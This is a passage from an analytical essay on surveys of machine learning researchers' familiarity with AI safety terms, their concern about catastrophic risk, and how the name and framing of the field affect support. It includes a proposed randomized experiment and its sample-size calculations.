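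The respondents rated their knowledge of four terms from the safety literature on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Another was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's later proposal for a friendly AI that would do what people would want if they were better informed.

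| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or know a fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

The abstract of Field's paper wrongly gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Since 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, the other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

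Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety may come from not knowing the literature. People who knew the terms were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23 for instrumental convergence, which explains about 5% of the variation in answers, and −0.10 for the alignment problem. Safety researchers may have produced part of the pattern, because they knew the terms and were much more worried than anyone else. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

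People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% of the respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much the same idea in ordinary words. Even within machine learning, 43% knew little or nothing about "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data, though many of them had probably done it.

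### How the definition affects support

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) described AI safety to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and asked how much priority it should have. They emailed 3,030 people in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. It described AI safety as work to make AI more robust, more trustworthy and more likely to do what its operator wants, and gave some examples. Of those who answered the question, 68% thought AI safety should be a higher priority than it was.

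Few engineers would object to anything in that definition. Someone building speech recognition wants it to cope with background noise, and nobody wants software that ignores its operator. The definition doesn't mention accidents, catastrophe or extinction, so a researcher who thought Bostrom's worries were absurd could easily be among the 68%.

A similar survey in 2016 used a stricter definition of AI safety: research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, beyond any reduction that comes from making AI more capable. Its examples included research on long-term existential risks. Only 47% of those respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions may explain the difference of 21 percentage points. Researchers may also have changed their minds in the three years between the surveys, and nobody can now tell how much each cause contributed.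 Both groups were asked about "AI safety", so the comparison suggests that support for a term can depend heavily on the definition given with it.

The definition may also have affected reported familiarity. Only 3% of the 2019 respondents said they were hearing of AI safety for the first time, whereas about a quarter of Gates's interviewees two and a half years later didn't know the term. A researcher who reads that AI safety means robustness will recognise a subject they have known for years, even if they never called it that.

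Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was to manage each of 13 problems over the next ten years. One was "value alignment", which they defined as AI systems being "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". Researchers rated it as less important than the American public did, and it was not among their top five, which included the safety of self-driving cars. The definition is so broad that respondents could have had very different things in mind, so the rating doesn't reliably show what they thought of alignment research.

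### How many researchers worry about catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the first three rounds had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It collected the answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

For that round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading venues in 2023. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main results. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Of these, 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power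 was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

By this measure, most machine learning researchers consider extinction possible, but the survey didn't measure how they would react to a speaker who opened with it. Portfolio also mentions a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. Many researchers seem to give the danger a substantial probability when asked, but seldom think of it first. Starting with a problem they already care about and then mentioning extinction would suit them fairly well.

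Among the other answers from 2024, 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI-generated falsehoods, such as faked videos, while 46% were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. A smaller, more recent survey produced a similar ranking. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published on AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% chose malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years and 28.2% chose economic and political effects. Both ranked above problems with alignment.

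The wording of a question can change the answers a lot. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Some of those 56 years may reflect a real difference between tasks and jobs, but AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. Wording mattered much less for the question about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of it got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for one. So nobody can assume in advance that a change of name will matter a lot, or that it won't.

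The Cybernews survey is also relevant to the term "AGI safety". It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of the researchers thought such a system already existed, and 3.9% thought nobody could ever build one. Steven Byrnes had admitted that his case for the name would weaken if people started applying "AGI" to weak systems. The percentages are rough because there were only 103 respondents, but a researcher who believes AGI has arrived will probably take "AGI safety" to mean work on today's chatbots.

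Nonresponse can bias all these surveys. Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they’ve created* says critics doubted the first AI Impacts survey, partly because the people running it were worried about extinction and partly because optimists might not have bothered to answer. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues looked for such bias in the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, but a low response rate always leaves some doubt. A self-selected audience can also be very unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the 2023 researchers with people at a Harvard event on the subject. The mean estimate of the risk was 16.2% among the researchers and 50.5% among the audience before the event, though the two questions differed slightly.

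The term "AI researchers" also covers people with quite different views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. A speaker addressing a university department should therefore be careful with figures that combine the two groups.

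In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%), and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of the respondents must therefore have agreed with both statements. A person can think that attending to these risks is part of a researcher's job and still think people worry about them too much, so agreeing with the first statement commits a researcher to very little.

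### Which introductions researchers like

At the end of 2022, Gates and Collin Burns published a small test of reading material, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They gave eight essays and talks to about 28 researchers picked at random from people with papers at leading machine learning conferences. The researchers rated each text from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table ranks the texts by their average ratings, with tied texts sharing a range of places.

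| Text | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, talk on researchers' views of AI | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, essay for language researchers | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Paul Christiano, talk on alignment research | 6–7 | not ranked | 4–7 |
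| Ajeya Cotra, essay on deep learning and alignment | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joe Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

The differences near the top are small. Steinhardt's average rating for liking was 5.7, and Gates's was 5.4. A reader of the post calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. The calculation assumes that different people gave the two sets of ratings, but the same people gave both, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Gates agreed that the gap was not statistically significant.

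Gates and Burns concluded that machine learning researchers prefer technical material that other machine learning researchers have written for them. This fits the first place of Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, and the last place of Carlsmith, a philosopher. But Christiano helped to develop RLHF, and his talk about current technical work was still among the least liked, while Gates, who is not a machine learning researcher, came second. The author's standing therefore can't fully explain the rankings.

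How much each text discussed existential risk doesn't explain the order by itself either. Carlsmith's talk was about existential risk, and some participants complained about texts that dwelt on it or on people's fears. Steinhardt's posts barely mentioned it. But Gates's talk dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout. It may have done well because it reported what researchers like the participants had said, including their objections. The texts also carried their authors' names, so the participants probably knew that Gates was running the study, and some may have been polite.

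The eight texts differed in several ways at once, so there were too few to separate the effects of style, author and subject. Everyone also read them in the same order, so a bad impression of Carlsmith's long argument, for example, may have carried over to Cotra's essay, which came later. A better test would use one essay and vary only the author's name, or only whether it includes a paragraph about extinction.

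The ratings also don't measure persuasion. Gates and Burns did not ask participants how much each text had changed their minds, which is what someone choosing a paper to send to a colleague would most want to know. A text that said nothing about AI risk might have scored well for agreement. One reader of the post pointed out that the better-liked texts tended to make weaker claims about existential risk, and worried that gentler introductions might lead people to work on less relevant problems.

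### Field's four readings

Field came closer to a proper experiment by randomly assigning each respondent one of four passages midway through his survey. One was from the same essay by Russell, and another was from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning mostly about other technologies. The third was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, used as the comparison, was a *Wired* article on preventing the malicious use of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

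The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Concern about catastrophic risks rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect of the readings and no significant difference between them. Respondents rated Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing. The same essay had ranked in the middle in Gates and Burns's test, so a text's rating depends partly on which texts it is compared with.

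This result can't settle whether to mention existential risk. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage. With groups of that size, comparing only the final answers would reliably detect only differences of almost a full point or more on the five-point scale. (Using the answers from before the reading would help, by an amount that depends on how consistent people's answers are.) Few people change their minds that much after reading for five minutes, so the survey would probably have missed an effect of realistic size.

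Another weakness of the design for this purpose is that Field asked participants about AGI, catastrophic risks and whether people can always switch off a badly behaved AI before they read a passage. Those who got the *Wired* article had therefore just been thinking about the subjects it avoids, unlike a student who hears about interpretability at a poster session and never hears about extinction.

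### Experiments on the public

In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested a version of the ethics researchers' complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Some of the more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater worry.

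This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two dangers. It is weaker evidence about funding, because funders do have fixed budgets. A funder who reads the same headlines might move money from work on hiring software to work on superintelligence without caring any less about women who are refused jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi also tested members of the public, who may react differently from academics. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found in a survey that 33% of people who work with AI had a favourable view of its long-term impact, compared with 10% of the public. A machine learning researcher could take the claim that AI may kill everyone as an accusation, because it is about their own work.

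### An experiment on the name

None of these studies varied only the name of the field. Gates and Field recorded which terms people knew, and the experiments compared whole texts or headlines. An inexpensive direct test would give participants the same short description of the work with a randomly chosen name, such as "AI safety" or "AGI safety", and ask whether they would be interested in attending a talk about it.

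Suppose that half of the people who see one name say yes, and the experimenters want to be able to detect a rise to 60% under another. They accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. The second figure is called the power of the test. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

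where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people in each group and 770 altogether. If one in ten replies, as in the surveys by Field and AI Impacts, the experimenters would have to invite about 7,700. Detecting a rise of only five points would take about four times as many.

Field's groups had 22 people each. By the same formula, a difference between them on a yes-or-no question like this one would have to be about 36 percentage points to be detectable, for instance a rise from 50% to 86%, which is a larger effect than almost anyone expects from a name.

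AI Impacts could run the test by adding one question to its next survey. Its 1,580 previous respondents would have been enough to test three names. Comparing every pair of names while keeping the overall chance of a false positive near 5% would take about 513 people per name, or 1,539 in total.

If the invitation email mentions "AI safety", people who dislike the term may delete the message before the experiment begins, leaving a sample unusually friendly to the term. The experimenters could leave the name out of the invitation, or randomly vary the name in the subject line and count how many people sign up for a real talk. Signing up is better evidence of interest than ticking a box, but it is much rarer, so each group would need about 2,200 people to detect a rise in sign-ups from 5% to 7%.

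Interest alone would also be a poor measure of a name, since a misleading name might attract the most people. After answering, the respondents could mark which projects they think the field includes on a list with items such as preventing car crashes, removing bias from hiring software and detecting deception by an AI. For this part, half of them should see only the name, as they would in a course catalogue, because a clear description could correct any misunderstanding before the experimenters measured it.

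The experimenters should also repeat the test every few years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes "AI safety" as "near-monopolized" by a circle of nonprofits that mainly fear existential risk. If academics have noticed this, fewer of them will now think of cars when they hear the term than did in 2022.

The experiment could also vary whether the description includes a sentence about extinction. Half of the people who see each name would read the sentence, and half would not. With two names, the same 770 people would be enough to estimate the average effects of the name and the sentence. Testing whether the sentence does more harm under one name than the other would take about 3,080 people to detect a ten-point difference.
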